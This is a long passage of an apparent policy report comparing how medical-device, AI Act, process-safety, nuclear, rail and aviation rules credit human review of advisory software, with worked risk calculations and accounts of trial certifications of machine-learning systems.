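In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators develop common approaches, published a way to grade medical software. Its matrix categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how strongly the software's information influences care. Software in Category IV has the greatest potential effect on patients or public health.

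| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software informs care if it sets out options or gathers information without triggering any immediate or near-term action. It drives care if it aids a diagnosis, predicts the risk of a disease, or guides the next test or treatment. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will use its output to take an immediate or near-term action. Whether the clinician can check the advice is not a direct factor in the matrix, though the matrix does assume that software affects the patient less when its information steers care less.

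These categories can overlap. The ten-year cardiovascular program drives care because it predicts disease risk, but it arguably also informs care because it triggers no near-term action. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explained that the FDA used this distinction in a 2019 draft and then abandoned it.

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation classifies medical software mainly by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Manufacturers certify class I products themselves, but for higher classes they need a notified body, an independent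 organisation that checks devices against the rules. The ten-year program would therefore need an outside assessment in Europe, although a manufacturer could sell it in the United States without FDA review.

Under Rule 11, software does not get a lower class just because a doctor makes the final decision. European guidance makes the rule less strict by applying the IMDRF matrix, so software that only informs care can stay in class IIa even when the patient's condition is critical.

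The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2025) would write a similar grid into the rule itself. COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health software companies, proposed an alternative in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). It would replace the distinction between driving and informing care with one based on whether a health professional oversees the output.

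| Possible harm | Rule 11 in force | Commission's proposal | COCIR's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III | III, or IIb if the software drives care, or IIa if it informs care | III without professional oversight, IIa with it |
| Serious deterioration | IIb | IIb, or IIa if the software drives or informs care | IIb without professional oversight, IIa with it |
| Less than serious | IIa | IIa | I |

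Lawyers read the Commission's wording in opposite ways. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025) expected some software to move into lower classes, where manufacturers would no longer need a notified body. Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul of medical device regulation* concluded that the change would confirm that almost no class I medical software exists. The text supports Bristows' reading, because it makes class I the default but puts software for non-serious situations in class IIa. COCIR adds that the sub-rules overlap and that, under the regulation, the highest applicable class prevails.

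COCIR's alternative would give far more weight to a doctor's oversight. Software for a critical condition would fall from class III to class IIa if a professional oversaw its output, and the manufacturer would then usually avoid the clinical investigation that class III requires. Similar reasoning underlies the minor rating of take-off calculators in aviation.

The reform is still moving through the EU's legislature. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos sanitarios* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. National governments agreed their own position on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement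 on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in its *Medizinprodukte* statement the same day that this position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members sell such checks, which COCIR's members pay for.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, and a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment. Medical software in class IIa or above normally qualifies under this article, so Rule 11 affects which AI advisers face the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and safety components in the supply of water,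 gas and electricity.

Article 6(3) offers an exemption to systems on the Annex III list, but not to those that enter through product law. As Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains, it applies where a system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. Addleshaw Goddard, a British law firm, sets out four conditions, any one of which is enough. The system may:

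- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make.

A program that converts ambulance notes into a standard form might qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task. A program that recommends how urgently to treat each patient probably would not, even if a nurse confirms every recommendation. The exemption also excludes any listed system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating a person's health from personal data. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

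Having a person involved is not enough to qualify for the exemption. In May 2026 the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exclude them from the class. This is almost the reverse of the American approach, in which a professional's ability to review advice can take software out of regulation. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

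Material influence is hard to judge before a system enters service, because it depends partly on the user. A recommendation has much more influence on a nurse who accepts whatever appears on the screen than on one who assesses the patient first. The provider must classify the system from its intended purpose, before it knows which kind of use will be more common.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. One amendment, which affects AI advisers in control rooms, provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. Whether a program that recommends settings to a power-grid operator counts may depend on whether an authority assumes that the operator will catch a dangerous recommendation, which the amendment does not settle.

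The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems classed as high-risk through product law from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A provider that lawfully places a system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Some decision support software may therefore remain outside the Act's oversight rules for years after 2028.

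Further changes could reduce the Act's role in medicine. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law protects people well enough to limit particular requirements of the Act, which could include human oversight. The pending device reform would move medical devices to the part of Annex I that already contains civil aviation. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that part, and sector rules are supposed to incorporate its requirements instead. EASA's draft specifications for trustworthy AI are an example of this arrangement.

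### The duty concerning automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name. It must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or override its output, and stop it if necessary. It must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. In this last requirement, the Act singles out systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as advisory systems do.

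Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital or an electricity company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It does not mention automation bias. Neither article makes the individual doctor or operator responsible for resisting that bias.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised this division in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argued that a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For instance, a hospital decides how many cases a radiologist must read in an hour, and the software's provider cannot change that. They also questioned whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. They would hold both providers and deployers accountable, and would have technical standards refer to current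 research on how people work with AI.

They also pointed out that the duty would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual or training course warns about automation bias, but a user who knows about the bias may still follow wrong advice. A single mistake is weak evidence of automation bias, because a doctor who agreed with a wrong diagnosis may have reached it independently. Article 14 does not set a minimum rate at which users must catch the system's errors, which would be easier to test.

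The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on training but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but does not require them to guarantee a particular level for any individual.

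### Reviewable advice and reviewed advice

The central objection to the American exemption is that a clinician may be able to review advice and still not do so. The review criterion concerns what the software enables and what its manufacturer intends, so a program can meet it even if most doctors never open the study reports. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day and took ten minutes to check a recommendation for each would spend more than three hours a day checking. In its exempt examples, the FDA specifies that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but it does not ask the manufacturer to show that professionals have that time in an ordinary clinic.

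Disclosure also helps with only some errors. A doctor may notice that a program used an old blood pressure reading or omitted a test result. It is much harder to find a mistake in a statistical model from a plain-language summary of how its developers built it. It takes experiments to find out whether explanations improve people's decisions at all.

The FDA addresses professionals' over-reliance on software by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption, since it expects checking to be least likely there, and by recommending that manufacturers put the most relevant information first so that users are not overloaded. It says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the review criterion. The agency has limited room to ask for more, because Congress wrote the exemption around the ability to review advice, and critics had already accused the FDA of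 adding conditions to it in 2022.

COCIR defends the use of human oversight in the European rules, arguing that authorities can audit it. They can ask whether a qualified professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether that person can reject it, and whether someone monitors the product's performance over time. COCIR accepts that oversight should be clinically meaningful "rather than merely formal". It also argues that harm from software is usually indirect, because someone has to act on the output before it can affect the patient.

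These questions are better than asking only whether a doctor is present, but COCIR's proposed rule would not require good answers to them. It would apply the lower class to output "intended to be used with healthcare professional oversight". COCIR objects to the Commission's proposal because manufacturers could get a lower class by describing their software as informing care instead of driving it. Under COCIR's rule, they could do much the same by stating that a professional will oversee the output.

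EASA's principle for tools used by aviation organisations is stricter because it relaxes the evidence required for a tool only where someone fully and independently verifies the output. A medical regulator could apply a similar condition by requiring trials in which clinicians receive some wrong advice, and granting the exemption or the lower class only if the clinicians catch enough of it. Neither the FDA's review criterion nor COCIR's proposal includes such a requirement.

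## How nuclear, process and rail standards credit the human operator

Engineers who assess chemical plants and fuel depots usually assume that an operator will respond correctly to an alarm at most nine times in ten, whereas the FAA lets an analyst assume that a recognisable failure is always corrected. The nuclear standard for control equipment sorts functions by their importance to safety, and rail standards have a less demanding class for equipment that has little effect on safety. Standards committees are now trying to fit AI into these schemes.

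### Integrity levels and layers of protection

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure is too high. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. Both assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs less than about once a year, the level depends on the probability that the function fails when needed.

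| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis to find the safety integrity level (SIL) they need. They estimate how often an event that could start an accident will happen, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. One layer may be an operator who responds to an alarm, and another an automatic trip that stops the process. If the result is too high, they must add a layer or make an existing one more reliable. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, most of IEC 61511 does not apply to a function below SIL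 1.

### The tenfold limit on alarm response

In older guidance on control systems, HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. It accepts 0.01 as the best achievable, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which the British authorities and fuel industry formed after the Buncefield depot fire of 2005, was more cautious. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), it set 0.1 as the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for an ordinary alarm function. The limit covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or switch the operator uses.

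A company can claim even this tenfold credit only if the operator can observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. The Leadership Group wanted analysts to allow for the slowest likely response, including that of an experienced operator who has never seen the alarm, which is quite possible on a well-run site. An operator must always be present, the alarm must stand out from others, and staff must have written instructions and regular practice. The sensor and the operator's means of responding must also be independent of whatever caused the problem and of the other layers.

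A company that claims more than a tenfold risk reduction must treat the whole alarm function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented function under IEC 61511. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, sets the same threshold. The Leadership Group asked for a specialist assessment of human error at each step of the response, and ruled out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator. Not all companies have followed this practice. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes some that gave alarms no credit and others that allowed a hundredfold reduction.

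The figure of 0.1 is a convention, and a site can use it without measuring its own operators. Logerot, of the automation company Emerson, questioned in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* (2022) whether companies do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. The 0.1 also has to cover equipment failures. In example calculations, *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* put the hardware's share of the failure probability at 0.045 for ordinary control equipment. That leaves about 0.055 for the operator, who would have to respond correctly about 94% of the time for the whole function to reach 0.1.

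### An overfilled tank

The Leadership Group illustrated the method with a depot where staff transfer fuel once a week and each transfer carries a 1% chance of an error that would overfill a tank. That gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 dangerous errors a year. If the alarm response fails one time in ten and an automatic trip fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years.

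Without credit for the alarm, the estimated frequency is one overflow in about 190 years. A company that tolerates one in 1,000 years would then need a trip that fails no more than once in 520 demands, which is much harder to build and maintain. Crediting the operator therefore saves money, which gives a company a reason to claim the credit.

The time condition is easy to check with numbers. The Leadership Group's example tank is 20 metres high and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The designers allow five minutes between the high-level alarm and the end of the flow. In that time 100 cubic metres enter and the level rises by 20 centimetres, so they set the alarm 20 centimetres below the level at which the trip acts. An operator who spends four of those minutes working out which tank is filling has one minute left to stop the flow.

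Independence is harder to achieve. If the operator who opened the wrong valve is also the one who will hear the alarm, that operator is part of both the cause and the protection. The Leadership Group would then leave the alarm out of the simple calculation, and the estimate would return to once in 190 years unless a more detailed analysis justified some credit.

Even a valid credit covers only the operator's response to a correct alarm. It does not measure how often an operator would catch wrong advice when no alarm sounds and the recommendation looks plausible. The Leadership Group's guidance on cross-checking is closer to that problem, although it was written for people who check each other's work. It warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check them, and it grades a check by how likely the checker is to repeat the original mistake. It advises companies to claim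 no credit for a check if they are in doubt or cannot justify it. Under that guidance, an operator who checks a program's recommendation against the same faulty gauge the program used would earn no credit.

### Categories in nuclear plants

IEC 61226 sorts the instrumentation and control functions that are important to safety in a nuclear power plant into three categories. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, have the main role in preventing an accident with unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement them, and Category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role. A function's category determines how strict the requirements are for designing and checking its equipment.

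A display's category depends on what operators need it for. If the safety analysis relies on a manual action to bring the plant under control after an accident, the readings operators need for that action can be in Category A. A display that only helps them understand a disturbance or run the plant more efficiently will usually be in Category C or outside the scheme. This works well as long as operators use displays as the analysis expects. If they come to depend on an efficiency program to diagnose faults, the program keeps its original classification until someone changes it.

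The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned Adelard, a safety consultancy, to report on how AI might fit into nuclear plants. The report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), is advice to ONR and not ONR policy. It distinguishes between systems that provide information, systems that provide advice and systems that act. Operators can typically check information against other sources, but advice is harder to check because it is hard to establish what range of advice a system might give or why it gave a particular piece. Adelard therefore thinks that giving a system's output the right weight is far more important for advice than for information.

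Adelard describes several reasons operators may miss an AI system's mistakes. They may trust the system on hard cases because it did well on easy ones. They may also keep trusting it after its accuracy has declined, for instance because of aging sensors. If a company bought the system to get more work out of its staff or to employ less skilled people, operators may have less time or knowledge to find mistakes. Explanations help only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and Adelard does not think current methods of explaining AI meet these conditions.

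Adelard considers "human in the loop", in which a person mediates all or key decisions, the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants. For more critical uses it suggests "human in command", in which the system acts only on request and only on specified tasks. Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in an AI component by itself, so the safety case has to rely on the wider system, including the operator. But it also expects that operators will be unable to verify results systematically when the AI processes vast amounts of data. Adelard recommends more research on how operators can detect AI errors. Until that research exists, a safety case that depends on operators detecting them will be hard to support.

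ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts set out shared principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI, as Kraev (2024) reported in *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators*.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no separate rule for AI that advises operators. In October 2024 it published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and it still describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance may help. On its recent web pages, the NRC calls AI "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the new wording to an executive order of September 2026.

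Some of those areas directly concern advisory systems. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that the assessment found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, including "implied manual actions" and one that covers training and human factors. NEI Magazine gives the example of digital advisers that could track radiation safety rules and recommend actions, although the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks.

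The NRC's working group preferred writing new guidance to making new rules or changing nothing. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. Fierce Network's opinion article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticised the NRC for calling its rules sufficient when it has none written for AI. The general rules still apply to a plant that installs an AI adviser, so "unregulated" is too strong, but the NRC has not said how an applicant should show that operators will notice the adviser's mistakes.

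### Basic integrity on the railway

European rail standards also use SIL 1 to SIL 4, with a class below SIL 1 called basic integrity. This class covers functions that do not affect safety, and safety-related functions that can tolerate more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Developers must still specify, test and document basic integrity software, but the standards prescribe fewer techniques for it than for SIL 1.

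A driver advisory system recommends a speed that will bring the train in on time and save energy. Railways generally make no safety claim for it, so it can be developed to basic integrity at most. The driver must obey signals and speed limits whatever the system recommends, and on many lines a separate train protection system brakes the train if the driver does not. A wrong recommendation should then only delay the train or waste energy. This reasoning is weaker where the protection system covers only some signals and speed limits, because a driver watching the advised speed may notice a signal late.

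### AI inside and outside the safety function

The older standards tightly restrict AI in safety functions. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. The rail software standard EN 50128 and the nuclear standard IEC 60880 are similarly strict. However, the IEC 61508 entry covers only AI used to correct faults, and "not recommended" still allows a developer to argue for an exception.

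In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in and around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report classifies AI by what it is used for.

| Usage level | Use of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions |
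| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop such a system, where automated decisions are possible |
| B2 | Used only to develop such a system, without automated decisions |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but able to affect one indirectly |
| D | Not part of a safety function, and kept from affecting one by segregation and control of its behaviour |

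TR 5469 also puts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I and partly cover Class II, which needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody yet knows of adequate methods. At Level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards are enough. The AI may also continue learning in service. At Level C, a Class II model needs the additional methods and a Class III model has no accepted route. The boundary between C and D therefore matters a great deal to vendors of advisory systems.

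A recent design for hydrogen-fuelled ships shows how hard it can be to place that boundary. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a program that forecasts how leaking gas will spread during refuelling. Control-room operators see the forecast and can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If it does, a conventional emergency shutdown acts without the AI. Because the shutdown is independent, the researchers classify the program as Level D.

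Level C seems a better fit. The program is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. If the shutdown fails once in a hundred demands and the ship has one demand a year, it will average one uncontrolled leak in 100 years. If operators trust forecasts that wrongly show the gas clearing, and demands rise to three a year, uncontrolled leaks become three times as frequent, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. In its guidance on control systems, HSE asks designers to consider this effect even for equipment that is not safety-related. Adelard similarly notes, in discussing independence, that an AI component with no connection to a safety function can still affect safety through the people who read its output.

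The program built by Flehmig and colleagues gives operators some help in judging its forecasts. It checks its input data, monitors itself for unfamiliar conditions and shows how uncertain each prediction is. On test data from gas releases in a rectangular channel, its average error in predicting concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01, and the researchers found its uncertainty estimates well calibrated. They had no open data from the ship compartment where the program would work, so its accuracy there is unknown. Adelard warns against treating an AI model's confidence value as a probability, but an operator dealing with a leak may well do so.

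TR 5469 accepts that a human supervisor can approve a system's decisions or intervene in critical situations, but notes that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will be a technical specification. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI within safety-related functions, for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and for AI used in development. Engineers will apply it together with existing safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that comments on its committee draft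 closed in April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft in October.

### A number, a category or no claim

The three treatments can lead to different results for the same product. If a program forecasts the level in a fuel tank and recommends when to slow the pumps, a process engineer could credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk, provided a separate alarm gave enough time to act. The main advantage of using a number is that the engineer has to consider how the operator might fail. But the assumed probability of failure stays at 0.1 however much the operator comes to rely on the program. If the operator began to miss three alarms in ten, overflows would triple, and the analysis would not change until someone measured the operator's response.

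A scheme like IEC 61226 would consider whether any planned action depends on the program. If operators needed its forecast to prevent an accident, the program would have to meet the standard for that action, and its makers could not argue for a less strict standard because a person makes the decision. This is stricter than a capped credit when the reliance is planned, but it misses reliance that develops later.

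The depot could also make no safety claim for the program or the operator's response to it, and install a trip reliable enough to prevent overflows on its own. This is usually the safest choice, because nobody has to predict how often the operator will catch bad advice. Designers must still estimate how often the trip will have to act, and bad advice can make it act more often. The approach also works only where an automatic barrier can prevent the harm. When a doctor follows a wrong diagnosis, for example, there is usually nothing comparable to stop the treatment.

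## Trial certifications of low-criticality machine learning

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives for a program if the safety assessment rates its worst failure as minor, and 62 if it rates that failure as major. Several teams have taken machine-learning designs through the shorter list, and some have tried to go beyond it. Their published work shows which checks the shorter list omits and what developers can learn about a neural network from the checks that remain.

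### What Level D leaves out

| Assurance level | Worst failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

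Half of the Level D objectives concern planning, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, which are much the same for any software. The rest concern the program itself, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) goes through them one by one. According to its tables, Level D includes four of the seven development objectives and nine of the 43 verification objectives.

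A Level D developer still has to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and test the finished program against them in normal and abnormal conditions. The developer does not have to meet the objectives for low-level requirements (those detailed enough to write code from), for checking the source code, or for measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised.

These objectives are the hardest to meet with a neural network. Nobody can trace its weights to requirements, and measuring code coverage doesn't help either. In conventional software, low coverage shows that tests have missed some branches, but a network performs the same arithmetic on every input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single random input exercised 100% of the code.

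Their solution depends on classifying the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. They assume that engineers train the model during system design and then hand it to the software team in that form, a practice borrowed from conventional model-based development. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so neither tracing nor coverage prevents this approach. They also assume that the model does not learn in service and that the ordinary software around it meets DO-178C in the usual way.

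The same weights could pass or fail depending on which document the developer puts them in. Avionics often load configuration tables from a separate parameter file, but Dmitriev and colleagues further assume that a network's weights will not be stored in one. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, even at Level D, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network.

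The trial certifications conclude that a machine-learning component can meet every applicable Level D objective by standard methods. That seems to be a correct reading of the standard, but largely because Level D does not require evidence about the network's internal workings. The evidence about its behaviour comes from tests against the high-level requirements, and if those tests miss a wrong output, the pilot has to catch it.

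### A runway sign reader at Levels D and C

As an example, the same group built a program that finds and reads airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann et al., 2023) describes three versions that share the same recognition task. One shows the signs to the pilot, and the researchers assign it Level D because the pilot keeps watching the surroundings and controls the aircraft. Another can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft passes a holding-position sign without clearance, which raises it to Level C. A version that steered an autonomous aircraft would need Level B or A.

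An earlier study had carried out a trial certification of the pilot display at Level D. For Level C, the team added a second network with a different architecture, written by a different person in another programming language. Each network was trained on images from a different flight simulator. A conventional program called the safety monitor compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid unless both give the same sign and roughly the same position in the image. Many errors that would have misled the pilot are therefore reported as a loss of the function instead.

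The monitor judges position by dividing the area where the two predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The researchers set the minimum at 0.32, which lets two boxes of equal size pass when only about half of each lies inside the other. They chose this figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to stop a given share of wrong readings. No threshold can catch a mistake that both networks make, which could happen if both simulators draw signs more clearly than they appear through a wet windscreen.

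Moving to Level C added 23 objectives that the team considered relevant to machine learning. The team met 14 directly. For four more, on testing the executable code, it tested the models on a development computer instead of the aircraft's hardware. For the last five, which include tracing and test coverage, it argued that the second network and the monitor make up for the missing evidence. The team also wrote software that links each training image to the conditions named in the requirements, so that a reviewer can see gaps. One published listing covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow.

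The argument also has a regulatory weakness, because it treats each network as Level D inside a Level C system. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA allows no such reduction for machine learning. The study also used no real camera images and no pilots. It shows that a team can assemble most of a Level C case for a network, but not that the sign reader works at an airport or that a pilot would notice a wrong sign.

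### A score in place of a checklist

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose a different way to certify systems at Level D. People review documents, judge ambiguous cases, and assess usability, while software tests the data and the model for accuracy, resistance to noise, and drift. Each activity receives a score out of 100, based on both human review and automated checks. The weighted average of these scores is the overall result, which the researchers call an assurance profile and compare to a nutrition label.

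Their example, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. It scored 78.2 for development, 90.0 for verification, 52.5 for quality assurance and 61.5 for configuration management:

0.30 × 78.2 + 0.35 × 90.0 + 0.20 × 52.5 + 0.15 × 61.5 = 74.7

The researchers class scores from 70 up to 80 as moderate assurance and declare that Air Sight meets the Level D criteria. Within the quality assurance category, its usability scored only 52 because users had difficulty interpreting its output in complex, fast-changing scenes. Usability makes up 35% of that category, which makes up 20% of the total, so usability accounts for 7% of the overall score. Even with a usability score of zero, Air Sight would have scored about 71 overall and kept its rating.

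DO-178C does not average results in this way, since good testing cannot compensate for an unmet objective. Averaging suits advisory systems especially poorly, because a model that users cannot interpret may be unsafe however well its developers documented the data. The severity rating is also a problem, because Level D reflects the effect of a failure on the aircraft, yet Sridhar and colleagues accept that the output may influence tactical decisions. Mistaking a civilian truck for a military one could have grave consequences on the ground without endangering the aircraft.

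The proposal is more useful on what happens after approval, which most of the other trials do not address. It would require recertification if accuracy fell below a set threshold, if the data or the model changed by more than 30%, or if the system moved to new conditions. It also calls for periodic checks for drift between these events. When the researchers added noise to their test images, the share of vehicles the model detected fell to 75%. They judged this decline too small to require recertification.

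### A trial with no user

One of the fullest attempts to apply EASA's guidance did not test its objectives for human factors and explanation. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed ADIMA, a system that uses the electrical behaviour of an aircraft's lights to identify which ones are connected to its computers. The crew never see ADIMA, so the researchers placed it at AI level 3B, beyond the levels that Issue 2 of the Concept Paper covers. They found many objectives inapplicable because EASA had designed them around a human user, including all the ethics objectives and, among those, the one on over-reliance.

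The trial shows what EASA's guidance drops at Level D, although ADIMA is not an advisory system. The team did not cover 13 objectives, seven of which would not apply to the Level D version, which controls cabin lighting. One of the seven requires bounds on how well the model generalises to new data.

The network that identifies lights recognised every known type in its training and validation data, but it failed on new data. It always classified an electric motor or an empty socket as a light, mostly with 100% confidence. The team had to add a second network to screen out unfamiliar inputs. This network screened out motors and empty sockets, but it passed a different make of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one. An advisory system with this weakness would give its user a wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty.

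Luettig and colleagues store their network's weights as parameter data under DO-178C, the option that Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled out as impossible to verify. ADIMA's networks are tiny by comparison, which may make verification easier, but an applicant could not tell from these two papers which treatment an authority would accept.

### From trials to products

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial and assigned it Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this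 evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which settles how one applicant will show compliance.

An issue paper approves a method, not a product in service. At a 2025 business aviation conference, Kyle Ford of Collins said the function offered nothing new to pilots and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

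The expected date of a first certified product has moved several times. Daedalean, a Swiss company whose camera system points out nearby aircraft to pilots, applied for approval in December 2021 and planned to certify the system at Level C in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois thought a system that warns of runway overruns might be certified before traffic detection. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

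More advisory systems are in development. In September 2026, EASA displayed ten AI systems, chosen from 50 entries, at a conference in Cologne. Ryan reported that one, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty when making decisions. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Attendees voted for the winners, so winning does not show that a system is safe.

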